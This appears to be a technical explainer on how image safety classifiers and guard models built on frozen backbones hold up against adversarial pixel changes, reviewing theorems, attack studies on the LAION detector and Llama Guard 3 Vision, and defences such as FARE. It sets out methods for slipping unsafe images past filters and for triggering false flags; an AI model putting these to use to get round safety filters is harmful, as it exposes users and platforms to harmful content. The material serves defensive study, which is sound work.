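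The theorem holds however the developers trained the backbone, but it requires a linear head and a loss that is limited in steepness and size. The pictures must also be sampled independently from the population of interest, and they can't include the classifier's training pictures, because the proof treats the classifier as fixed. A safety filter may not meet the sampling condition, because attackers can choose to submit the pictures that are easiest to push across the boundary. A low average loss on ordinary uploads doesn't rule out such pictures.

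The second theorem applies to single pictures and avoids this problem. Let f(x)ⱼ be the head's score for class j and Wⱼ the weights that produce it. A picture that the head assigns to class y keeps that label under every permitted change if

largest movement of the embedding ≤ the smallest value, over the other classes j, of |f(x)ᵧ − f(x)ⱼ| / ‖Wᵧ − Wⱼ‖

With only two classes, safe and unsafe, the right-hand side becomes |s(x)|/‖w‖, the distance to the boundary. In the example above, that is 0.3.

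Nern and colleagues tested this guarantee with linear heads on two backbones that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The first was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, and the second on the larger photographs of ImageNet. They attacked the first with a budget of 8/255 and the second with a budget of 1/255.

| Backbone | Task for the new head | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Pictures that met the guarantee |
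|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (objects) | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 84.0% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (landscapes) | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every picture that met the guarantee kept its label under attack. But Nern and colleagues estimated the largest movement with PGD, which may miss the true maximum, so the percentages in the last column may be too high.

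The ImageNet results also show that a backbone's robustness can depend on the pictures it receives. At the same budget, the backbone's sensitivity score was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on the landscapes, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Part of the increase may come from enlarging tiny pictures, which fills them with uniform blocks. Even so, a developer who measures sensitivity on ordinary photographs can't assume the same value for drawings or screenshots.

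### Why a weak guarantee doesn't prove that an attack exists

On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 backbone, 42.2% of the pictures survived the PGD attack, but only 13.4% met the guarantee. According to the inequality, the other 28.8% could have crossed the boundary, but PGD didn't find a way to make them cross. This gap exists because the inequality assumes the worst case, in which the embedding moves as far as it can and directly toward the boundary. But the pixel change that moves the embedding furthest may move it mostly parallel to the boundary.

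The first theorem's bound is just as loose in practice. In the same test, the bound on the increase in average loss was about 8.6, while the attack raised the loss by 0.74.

The bound also depends on how a researcher calculates it. A common approach uses a Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the backbone can stretch the distance between any two inputs. The embedding moves by at most L times the length of the pixel change. If all 150,528 values change by 8/255, that length is 12.2, so L must be below about 0.025 to guarantee that the embedding moves by less than 0.3. A constant that covers every picture is likely to be far larger, even if the backbone is much steadier around the picture being checked.

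Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, calculated the stretch around individual inputs rather than globally, and took account of units in the network that stay switched off when the input changes slightly. For typical simple networks, this gave constants two to three times smaller than the global one. The smaller constants gave stronger guarantees for the same classifiers, so some of the apparent weakness had come from the method of calculation.

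### Heads with more than one layer

Nern and colleagues' theorems don't cover non-linear heads, such as the multilayer perceptron in the LAION detector. The same reasoning gives a weaker bound if the head's Lipschitz constant replaces ‖w‖. For a head of stacked layers, the product of the layers' largest stretches is an upper limit on that constant. If two layers can each stretch distances up to fivefold, the limit is 25, and the embedding must move at least 0.12 to cancel a score of 3.

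With a curved boundary, the direction that lowers the score fastest changes from place to place, and a picture with a high score can lie close to a bend in the boundary. But adding layers to the head doesn't make the embedding more stable. If an attacker can move an unsafe picture's embedding very close to a safe one's, any head that classifies the safe picture correctly and doesn't change abruptly around it will misclassify the unsafe one. The grey-box attack on the LAION detector worked this way despite the head's extra layers.

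### The same weaknesses under new heads

The theorems show that a stable backbone protects a linear head. An unstable backbone doesn't necessarily make the head fail, because the embedding might move only in directions to which the head gives no weight. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the backbone's weaknesses carry over in practice.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares eight frozen backbones with the same architecture but different training. Seven were trained without labels, and the eighth was an ordinary supervised model. The table shows five of them, with accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over a group of other recognition datasets. The accuracies under attack are averages over several attack methods, so the strongest method alone would lower accuracy more.

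| Backbone | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 80.5% | 40.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 80.3% | 37.8% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 80.7% | 35.6% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 74.6% | 31.2% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 79.2% | 32.4% |

Under attack, MoCoV3 lost the smallest share of its accuracy both on ImageNet and on the other datasets. The four backbones that lost the most on ImageNet also lost the most elsewhere, in the same order. The linear heads kept the strengths and weaknesses of their backbones even though they were trained for new tasks. Clean accuracy predicted robustness poorly, since SwAV did slightly better than MoCoV3 on clean ImageNet images but much worse under attack.

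The pattern did not hold for finding objects in a picture or outlining them. Performance fell by roughly three quarters or more with every backbone, and the supervised model was no longer clearly worse than most of the others. These tasks use large networks on top of the backbone, which may add their own weaknesses, whereas a single linear layer is much less able to add any. The attacks were also different, which may explain some of the change.

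Freezing a backbone preserves its robustness as well as its weaknesses. When Nern and colleagues adapted the CIFAR-100 model to CIFAR-10, retraining the whole model gave higher clean accuracy than adding a linear head (94.2% versus 70.9%) but lower robust accuracy (3.9% versus 42.2%). *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) also found that a linear head preserves a backbone's robustness better than other ways of adapting it. But with the ImageNet backbone, which was very sensitive on CIFAR-10 images, full retraining gave higher robust accuracy than the linear head (38.4% versus 15.8%).

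Ordinary training does not guarantee that a backbone has any robustness to pass on. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, for a simplified model with one hidden layer, that a backbone can be the best possible on unaltered data and still leave every later task open to attack. The proof does not show that every ordinarily trained backbone has this weakness.

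### Does it help to keep the head secret?

A grey-box attacker doesn't know w, so they can't calculate which direction lowers the score fastest. They can still push the embedding far from its starting point, or towards the embeddings of images that any reasonable head would classify as safe.

Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, measured how much less effective an attack is when it doesn't use the head. They separately trained two networks of the same design on the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, calculated attacks on one, and tested them on the other. One attack used the first network's head. The other used only its features, pushing each picture's features away from the average for its own class and towards the averages for other classes. The table gives the second network's accuracy.

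| Pixel budget | Attack using features only | Attack using features and head |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 85.13% | 85.75% |
| 2/255 | 66.87% | 67.41% |
| 4/255 | 37.64% | 35.24% |
| 8/255 | 10.57% | 11.01% |

The two attacks did about equally well. At 8/255, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The head in the comparison belonged to the attacker's own network, so the experiment doesn't show what knowing the target's exact weights would add. The attacker also knew the classes and had labelled examples. But the test was harder in one respect than attacking a frozen public backbone, because the attacker had only a similar network, not an exact copy of the target's features.

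Abdelkader and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the backbone but nothing about the new task, including its classes. The target was a frozen ImageNet backbone with a new linear head trained on CIFAR-10. They altered each image to push it towards a different ImageNet class, relying on the changed features to confuse the head. The classifier's error rate rose from 22.10% to 66.19%.

Random noise of the same size, however, raised the error rate to 44.38%, so the classifier was evidently fragile to begin with. About half of the 44-point increase would have happened without any optimisation, which leaves roughly 22 points as the effect of the attack. The paper also says the target and the attacker used the same backbone but gives different sizes for the two, so it isn't clear whether the attacker had an exact copy. The test supports the claim that a public backbone is useful to an attacker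 who knows nothing about the task, but less strongly than the headline figure suggests.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, looked for a single perturbation that would work on every picture. They trained a generator to produce it using only a public backbone and unrelated pictures. The training pushed the altered pictures' embeddings away from those of the originals and changed the pictures' fine texture. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, they attacked backbones from 14 training methods, each with classifiers for four datasets. Depending on the training method, the average success rate was 61% to 88% for backbones trained on CIFAR-10 and 67% to 83% for those trained on ImageNet. The least successful combination reached 30%. The attack remained effective after users retrained the whole backbone for their own task.

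These rates probably overstate how often the attack would bypass a safety head. Zhou and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, on tasks with between ten and a thousand classes, whereas a bypass requires the head to mistake an unsafe picture for a safe one. Their plots also show the altered pictures gathered in one region of the embedding space, away from ordinary pictures. A two-class head might classify that whole region as safe, letting nearly every altered picture through, or as unsafe, letting none through.

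Keeping the head secret also offers less protection if the operator returns exact scores. A linear head on 768 numbers has only 769 unknowns, and when the backbone is public, each score gives an attacker one equation in those unknowns. A pass-or-block result reveals much less per query.

### Attacks that carry over between detectors

Deepfake detectors make a decision closer to a safety head's. They judge whether a face is authentic or manipulated, and the attacker wants a manipulated picture to pass as authentic. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors by combining six backbone designs, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training pictures. They calculated attacks on each detector, with a budget of 8/255, and tested those attacks on the other 59. Each detector's results include only manipulated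 pictures that it had caught before the attack.

Mamede and colleagues used two attack procedures. AutoAttack combines several searches against one detector. CW-EOT searches for a change that still fools the detector after the picture has been slightly rotated, shifted, resized or blurred with noise. To isolate one factor, such as backbone design, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that didn't, holding the other factors fixed.

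| What the two detectors have in common | Added success, AutoAttack | Added success, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone design | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pre-training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training pictures | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of network | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All 60 detectors in the study were fully retrained, so no two had identical backbone weights. Attacks were still much more likely to carry over between detectors that shared a design and pre-training. Safety heads on the same frozen backbone also share the exact weights, so attacks should carry over between them at least as easily. This is an inference, because the study included no frozen backbones.

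Attacks calculated on one randomly chosen detector had low success rates, 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues then found that, on average, 96.4% of pictures got past a detector with at least one of the perturbations calculated on the others. The average was still 64.5% when they excluded detectors that shared the target's backbone design or its complete set of manipulated training pictures, though the remaining detectors could share its pre-training. Both averages are upper limits, because an attacker without feedback wouldn't know which perturbation to choose. An attacker who can see verdicts and try again might get closer to them. An operator who tests a secret head with attacks from only one other model could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

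### When the protected model has the same backbone

A safety head may screen images for a vision-language model that uses the same backbone. Hiding something from the head may then also hide it from the model, which could make some bypasses of little use to the attacker. For example, if someone who wants help with a weapon alters a photograph of it until its embedding resembles that of a kitchen, the model may describe a kitchen too. None of the experiments described here attacked an image safety head and the model behind it together, so this and what follows are arguments, not measured results.

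The protection depends on how much of the embedding the attack disturbs. In the example at the start, a white-box attacker needs to turn the embedding by as little as 17 degrees, which leaves a cosine similarity of 0.955 with the original. The change could be concentrated in the one direction that the head uses, leaving most of the information about the picture intact. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) found a similar separation between classifying and outlining objects. They put heads for both tasks on the same frozen DINOv2 backbone, and attacks designed for one head worked best against that head and carried over poorly to the other.

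The head and the language model can also use different features. A CLIP-based head usually receives only the class token, while the language model typically receives all the patches. This is probably why suppressing text in the class token helped vision-language models so little, and an attack on the class token might likewise leave the patches readable to the language model.

Attacks on the backbone as a whole are more likely to affect more than one task. Pulfer and colleagues searched, without using any head, for pixel changes that made a picture's features as different as possible from the originals. These changes disrupted several tasks at once. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports a similar effect from a single perturbation of CLIP's visual features and attention.

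Keeping the head secret may therefore help more here than when a person views the picture. An attacker who knows w can try to make a small change to the features that leaves the rest of the picture readable to the model. Without w, they may have to disturb the features more broadly and risk making the picture unreadable to the model too. The benefit of secrecy could disappear if an attacker searched for a change that lowers the head's score while keeping the model's patch features almost the same. Such a search is possible in principle because both sets of features come from public weights, but how often it would succeed is unknown.

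None of this helps when the harm comes from people seeing the image. On a website that screens uploads, for example, if an altered picture gets past the head, viewers still see the harmful content.

Sharing a backbone is a clearer disadvantage if the operator relies on the protected model as a second check that refuses when it recognises something harmful. Suppose the head and the model each miss 10% of unsafe images. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of unsafe images get past both, but if they miss the same images, 10% do and the second check adds nothing. A check with a different backbone should reduce the overlap, but the deepfake detectors with different backbone designs were still vulnerable to many of the same attacks.

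## How do image safety classifiers hold up against small pixel changes?

Most of the attack experiments described so far used object or face classifiers. Croce and colleagues attacked a safety head, the LAION detector, so their results apply much more directly to safety heads. They also tested two ways of making detection harder to fool. The first uses a CLIP backbone further trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The second runs that detector alongside LAION's and flags an image if either one does.

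### What the experiment tested

The images came from a public collection sorted by content. Neutral images counted as safe and pornographic ones as unsafe. Some experiments also used a third class, sexualised images, as a buffer, but the comparison with the LAION detector excludes it because that detector has only two output classes. The task is therefore easy. The test contained no violence or self-harm and few borderline images, so a near-perfect score without an attack doesn't show how the detector handles such images.

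The paper is unclear about whether the 1,000 test pictures are the total or the number per class. Every score without an attack is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 per class, so the counts below assume that.

The attack was the grey-box search described earlier, which moves an unsafe picture's embedding towards those of 16 safe pictures, here with a budget of 8/255. The quantity to minimise was the total squared distance to the 16 embeddings. All embeddings have length 1 here, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and the total is:

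32 − 2 × (sum of the 16 cosine similarities)

The total falls from 25.6 to 6.4 as the average similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the attack pulls the unsafe picture towards the average direction of the safe ones. The search took 200 steps with a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. To make safe pictures look unsafe, the attacker swapped the two classes.

The table shows the percentage of pictures that each detector classified correctly.

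| Detector | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, no attack | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Nearest neighbour, ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, robust CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| LAION detector or robust CLIP | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

### The LAION detector

The LAION detector missed 2 of the 500 unsafe pictures before the attack and 359 after it. When the attacker also knew the head, the detector missed all 500, even though the head has four layers rather than one.

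In the grey-box attack, the attacker chose a direction without knowing where the head's boundary was, and the embeddings of 141 pictures (28.2%) didn't cross it. This doesn't show that the detector is partly robust, because the search succeeded every time once it could use the head's score.

LAION's head is public, so the zero applies to the detector as downloaded. The 28.2% is a better guide to a private head on the same backbone, but it may be optimistic because the experiment counts one attempt per picture, and a real attacker could try again with 16 different safe pictures. A private head may also not stay private if it runs on users' devices. In May 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that Skyld, a start-up that sells protection for AI models, claimed to have extracted Google's SafetyCore filter from Android and to have got slightly altered explicit pictures past it. The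 report included no reply from Google and no independent confirmation.

Croce and colleagues altered the pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, the size the backbone receives, so both LAION figures are for altered pixels that reach the backbone intact. A website usually receives a larger file, then shrinks and perhaps compresses it, which could weaken the perturbation. Testing whether those steps protect the classifier would require an adaptive attack that includes them.

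### A detector on a sturdier backbone

The nearest-neighbour detectors are similar to safety heads, but they don't count as safety heads because they have no trained head. They store the embeddings of 500 neutral and 500 pornographic pictures and give each new picture the class of the most similar stored one. Those 1,000 pictures are less than 1% of the number LAION used to train its head, yet the detector on the robust CLIP caught 98.4% of the unsafe pictures without an attack and 82.8% under the grey-box attack.

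The ordinary CLIP in the second row of the table is a fairer comparison for the robust CLIP's 82.8% than the LAION detector's 28.2%. The LAION and robust CLIP backbones have different designs, and only one of their detectors has a trained head. The ordinary CLIP has the same design as the robust one and used the same kind of detector, but it caught only 4.2% under attack. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from the extra training, which penalises the backbone when a small pixel change moves the embedding.

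The LAION detector did better than the nearest-neighbour detector on ordinary CLIP, probably because the attack makes a picture more similar to safe pictures, and the nearest-neighbour detector measures only similarity to stored pictures.

The attacker in these tests didn't know which pictures the detector had stored, and Croce and colleagues report no test against an attacker who did. That attacker would have an easier task, because the altered picture would only need to be more similar to one stored safe picture than to any stored pornographic picture, rather than resemble 16 safe pictures on average. The robust detector's 82.8% is therefore comparable with the LAION detector's 28.2%, but not with the LAION detector's 0%.

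Tests on a different task make it less likely that the robust backbone only looked strong because the attack's search got stuck. The task was to judge which of two pictures is more similar to a third, and the robust CLIP's accuracy was 74.3% after both 50 and 1,000 attack steps. A black-box attack with 5,000 queries found no further errors. These tests used a budget of 4/255 and didn't involve unsafe pictures.

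A smaller experiment covered guns. The unsafe pictures showed rifles, assault rifles and revolvers, and the safe ones showed animals and ordinary objects such as computers and car wheels. With a budget of 8/255, the attack cut the share of gun pictures caught from 99.1% to 9.9% with ordinary CLIP, and from 98.0% to 92.4% with the robust version. The 92.4% probably overstates the robust backbone's performance, because the test pictures came from the ImageNet training set. The backbone's extra training also used ImageNet pictures, so it probably included many of the same ones. Without any attack, both versions wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe pictures.

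### When 91.0% is a lower bound

Combining the LAION detector and the robust detector, so that a picture is flagged if either one flags it, caught 91.0% of the attacked unsafe pictures. But Croce and colleagues attacked each detector separately rather than attacking the combination directly, which gave two altered versions of every picture. They counted a picture as caught if either detector flagged the version designed to fool that detector.

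They describe the result as a lower bound on the combination's robustness, which is correct if each separate attack is the strongest possible within the pixel budget. To get past the combination, a single altered picture has to fool both detectors. If the strongest attack on the LAION detector fails for some picture, no permitted change fools that detector, so the combination flags every version. If both attacks succeed, the picture counts as missed, even though the change that fools one detector might not fool the other. With the strongest attacks, the count of detected pictures can therefore be too low but not too high.

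A weaker attack can make the measured share of pictures caught too high. Some change might get a picture past both detectors, but if the search against the LAION detector doesn't find it, that detector flags the version the search did produce, and the picture counts as caught. An attacker with a better search could still get the picture through.

The attack on the LAION detector was not the strongest possible, because it ignored the detector's head. The robust detector alone missed 86 of the 500 attacked pictures. The combination missed 45, which gives the 91.0%, so the LAION detector caught 41 pictures that the robust detector missed. An attacker who knows LAION's published head can get all 500 pictures past the LAION detector. The combination would then lose those 41 catches and fall to the robust detector's own 82.8%. Even that rate isn't guaranteed, because the attack on the robust detector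 didn't use its stored pictures.

The combination might still catch more than 82.8% against a fully informed attacker, because fooling both detectors with one change is harder than fooling each with a separate change. Only a joint attack, which searches for a single change that works on both, would measure this. Another result from the same study suggests that using several backbones adds little protection by itself. DreamSim, a similarity measure that joins the embeddings of three ordinary backbones, labelled 95.6% of unsafe pictures correctly without an attack and 5.4% under an attack on all three. That test included the buffer class, and none of the three backbones was robust. A joint attack on LAION's detector and the robust one would also have to shift the robust detector's embedding, which is much less sensitive to pixel changes.

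### The cost on safe pictures

Without an attack, the LAION detector wrongly flagged 1.8% of the safe pictures, the robust detector 7.8%, and the combination 10.4%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the combination could flag at most 1.8% + 7.8% = 9.6% even if the two detectors never flagged the same safe picture. Some of the numbers must come from different runs or samples, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

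In a million unaltered uploads of which 1,000 are unsafe, the LAION detector would catch 996 unsafe pictures and wrongly flag about 18,000 safe ones. The combination would catch 998 and wrongly flag about 104,000, which is two more catches and about 86,000 more false alarms. The combination helps much only when people submit altered pictures.

Croce and colleagues were thinking of cleaning training data, where losing a tenth of the safe pictures may be acceptable if it keeps harmful ones out. A dataset with billions of pictures can spare them, and no user has to appeal a wrong decision. A website that blocks one in ten harmless uploads would soon have to add human review or drop the rule.

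The combination does even worse when the attacker alters safe pictures to make them look unsafe. It classified only 9.3% of them correctly, compared with 13.1% for the LAION detector and 56.4% for the robust detector. The attacker has to fool only one of the two detectors, because a single flag is enough to block the picture. Adding the robust detector can't help with these pictures, since it can't cancel a flag from the LAION detector. The 9.3% is an upper bound on the combination's accuracy under attack, because a better search could only lower it, and an attacker who knows the LAION detector's head can bring it down to zero.

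### Who would want a false alarm?

Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, mention attacks that make a classifier flag safe images, but set them aside in a footnote because they don't see a useful goal in them. These attacks don't directly help anyone get harmful content through, but somebody could use them to get a competitor's pictures blocked, or put altered pictures online so that other people run into trouble when they upload them. They can also help harmful content through indirectly, because an operator who gets too many complaints may raise the threshold or switch the filter off, and then unaltered harmful pictures get through too. Large guard models have the same weakness. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, found that an attacker with full access to any of four such models could alter safe images so that the model usually judged them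 unsafe.

The harm from false flags depends on what the operator does with them. If a flag sends the picture to a reviewer, the attack wastes the reviewer's time. If the classifier blocks pictures automatically, or if repeated flags lead to a suspended account, the attack can shut out users who have done nothing wrong. An operator who measures only missed unsafe pictures won't notice the false flags.

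### Do larger guard models do better?

Chi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision against attacks that make harmful content look safe. The model has 11 billion parameters and classifies parts of a conversation, either the user's request with its picture or the assistant's reply. Its developers say it isn't meant as an image safety classifier, so its results are only loosely comparable with those of the LAION detector.

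The test used 100 harmful conversations whose requests included a picture. The attacker had full knowledge of the guard model and, for the tests on replies, also knew the harmful reply in advance. The attacker altered only the picture, using up to 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the probability that the guard would output "safe".

| Pixel budget | Harmful requests missed | Harmful replies missed |
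|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

A limit of 255/255 per pixel lets the attacker replace the picture entirely. That would be pointless on a site that screens uploads, because the harmful picture would be gone. But in a conversation, the harm can be in the request or the reply, so a picture that serves only to mislead the guard can still be useful to the attacker.

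Harmful replies were much harder to disguise than harmful requests. Chi and colleagues explain that the guard judges a reply mainly by its text, which the attacker couldn't change by altering the picture. Text may also explain why the guard still caught 18% of the harmful requests when the attacker could change the picture without limit, since some requests are plainly harmful in words alone. A safety head that receives only the picture can't use text in this way.

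Against an attacker with full knowledge and a budget of 8/255, the guard caught 30% of the harmful requests, while the LAION detector caught none of the unsafe pictures. Qu and colleagues also found that prompted vision-language models were more robust than small classifiers. But the guard's access to text accounts for at least some of its advantage, and the PGD search may account for more, because its steps may have been too large. Each step changed a colour value by 0.1. If values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about 25/255, three times the budget. Every step would then overshoot, and projection would pull the value back to the limit. A search with smaller steps might have found perturbations that this one missed.

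Chi and colleagues regard their results as a reasonable upper bound on how vulnerable the guard is in practice. They are right that few real attackers would know as much as their tests assume, particularly about a reply that the system withholds. But another search might succeed where theirs failed, so the figures aren't an upper bound on what an equally well-informed attacker could achieve. The 70% figure also has a margin of error of about nine points because it comes from only 100 conversations.

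The guard is also vulnerable to attacks through text. In a separate test on 100 conversations without images, adding an optimised string of characters to the request raised the share of harmful requests that the guard missed from 4% to 72%. The same string had much less effect on the guard's classification of replies, raising the share of harmful replies it missed from 16% to 30%. Putting the string in the reply itself raised that share to 75%, but an attacker would need to control what the protected model writes to do this.

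Chi and colleagues therefore recommend checking both the request and the reply, and adding a text-only filter to checks that involve images. Checking the reply gives an operator who uses a safety head to protect a chat model a second chance to notice harm, but a site that screens uploads for human viewers has no reply to check.

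## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

The right defence depends on the failure. More labelled images can fix a poorly trained head, but they don't stop small pixel changes from moving the embedding. An operator can change the head, the backbone, the processing around the model or the system that acts on the classifier's output. Each change adds computing, false alarms or staff time.

### Changing only the head

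The head takes the least compute to change because developers can train it on stored embeddings. A retrained linear head takes no longer to run than the old one.

More varied training data helps when the embedding contains the harmful feature but the head never learned to use it. Adding only unsafe images tends to make the head flag more images of every kind, which raises false positives. Safe look-alikes, such as photos of weapons in a museum, help the head distinguish safe images from unsafe ones.

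Developers can also aim for a larger margin, which is the distance between the training embeddings and the boundary. That distance is |s(x)|/‖w‖, so they add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training loss to favour small weights that still separate the classes. A larger margin makes verdicts more stable under blur and compression, but the backbone limits how large it can be. Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, so any boundary between them lies within 0.1 of at least one. If λ is too large, the head stops separating such pairs and makes more errors, possibly including false positives.

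The starting weights matter too. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear head on labelled pictures to detect AI-generated ones, keeping the image encoder frozen. They changed little about the head except its starting weights. Instead of the usual random weights, they used the backbone's text embeddings of the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo".

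On nine collections of web pictures, average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 92.9% with the Perception Encoder backbone and from 81.4% to 98.5% with MoEViE. A random start at the same lower learning rate reached 87.9% with MoEViE, so part of its gain came from the learning rate. The gain also depends on what the backbone learned from captions. With OpenCLIP, which associated generated pictures most closely with the phrase "modern design", accuracy fell from 69.2% to 61.3%. With SigLIP2, it didn't change.

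The text-based start raised average accuracy on pictures degraded by blur or JPEG compression from 86.8% to 94.8% with Perception Encoder and from 71.3% to 82.9% with MoEViE. The head that scored 94.8% scored only 90.2% on the benchmark's undegraded pictures, so either the degradation removed misleading detail or the two averages aren't fully comparable.

These figures don't measure resistance to an attacker, because blur and compression change a picture without regard to the head, while an attacker looks for the change that lowers the score most. The new start changes only w in the gradient J(x)ᵀw. It leaves the backbone's part, J(x), unchanged, so an attacker can move the embedding as easily as before.

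A text-based start may even help an attacker. When Cai and colleagues swapped the two phrases, Perception Encoder's accuracy on web pictures fell to 38.7%, so the trained weights evidently stayed close to their starting values. Anyone who guesses the phrases could therefore approximate a private head with the public text encoder. Text written on a picture might also change the head's output, because the head would resemble the zero-shot skin-lesion classifier, whose predictions changed when researchers wrote a diagnosis on the picture. Both risks are inferences, since Cai and colleagues didn't test attacks.

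They report balanced accuracy, which averages recall on both classes and so doesn't give a false-positive rate. One variant, which started from "AI generated" alone, produced many false positives by scoring real photographs as generated. Raising the threshold increased accuracy on web pictures from 77.1% to 96.6%, but reduced it on standard benchmarks from 95.1% to 87.7%. Developers who adapt the method to a safety head should probably describe safe pictures as well as unsafe ones.

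### Training the backbone to resist attacks

To make the embedding harder for an attack to change, developers have to unfreeze the backbone and train it on adversarial images. They then freeze it again and add a classifier head. TeCoA and FARE are two ways of doing this for CLIP.

TeCoA stands for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such methods, ordinary adversarial training damages CLIP because it breaks the link between pictures and captions. TeCoA keeps the captions in the objective:

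minimise over φ: the sum over training pictures of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( e^(f_y(x+δ)) / Σₖ e^(f_k(x+δ)) )

Here f_k is the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the embedding of a caption for class k, and y is the correct class. The fraction is the correct caption's share among all the captions. Its negative logarithm is the loss, which is small when the share is close to 1 and grows as the share falls. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted pixel change δ that makes the loss largest. In the outer minimum, the developers adjust the image encoder φ to reduce that loss while keeping the text encoder fixed.

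CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant before comparing them. Suppose three captions have scaled similarities of 3, 1 and 1, and the first is correct. Its share is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If an attack changes the similarities to 1, 3 and 1, the share falls to 0.11 and the loss rises to 2.24. Training then pushes the attacked picture back towards its correct caption.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with this objective. The captions cover only ImageNet classes, so the objective doesn't protect embeddings for other concepts. Cosine similarity also ignores an embedding's length, so training may change the length without changing the loss, and this can change the verdict of a head that uses the raw embedding. With the toy weights (4, −1) and b = −1, the embedding (0.45, 0.89) scores −0.09 and passes, but doubling its length raises the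 score to 0.82 and gets it flagged.

Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor captions:

minimise over φ: the sum over training pictures of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x+δ) − φ_orig(x)‖²

φ_orig is a frozen copy of the original backbone, and φ_orig(x) is its embedding of the unaltered picture. The new backbone φ has to return nearly the same embedding even after the worst permitted change. Because δ can be zero, the objective also keeps the embeddings of unaltered pictures close to the old ones.

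### Why closeness to the old embedding matters

Several heads often share one backbone, as in NeMo Curator. Switching to a backbone that represents images differently would mean retraining every head and recalculating every stored embedding.

FARE's loss can be used to bound how much an old head's score changes. If the loss for a picture is 0.01, the new embedding lies within 0.1 of the old one, with or without an attack. The score from an old linear head with ‖w‖ = 10 can then change by at most 1, so a picture that scored 3 still scores at least 2. This bound may not hold in practice, because ten steps of PGD only approximate the maximum loss, and a low loss in training doesn't guarantee a low loss on new pictures.

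Schlarmann and colleagues tested how closely the FARE and TeCoA encoders match the original CLIP encoder by swapping each into LLaVA 1.5 without retraining anything else. LLaVA's average score on captioning and questions about pictures was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE and 61.6 with TeCoA, where FARE and TeCoA were both trained at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The researchers also measured zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets that weren't used in training.

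| Backbone | Training budget | No attack | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's clearest advantage is on unaltered pictures. Its lead over TeCoA in the last column depends on one dataset of tissue samples. That dataset has only two classes, and FARE scored about 50% on it with or without an attack, no better than guessing. Without it, the two tie at about 31%. An attack can't change the output of a classifier that always gives the same answer, so robust accuracy is of little use unless the classifier also does well on unaltered pictures.

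Losses can also be much larger than average on pictures unlike the training set. On satellite photographs, FARE at 4/255 reduced accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%. An operator whose uploads include many drawings, scans or screenshots should measure the loss on those pictures before switching backbones.

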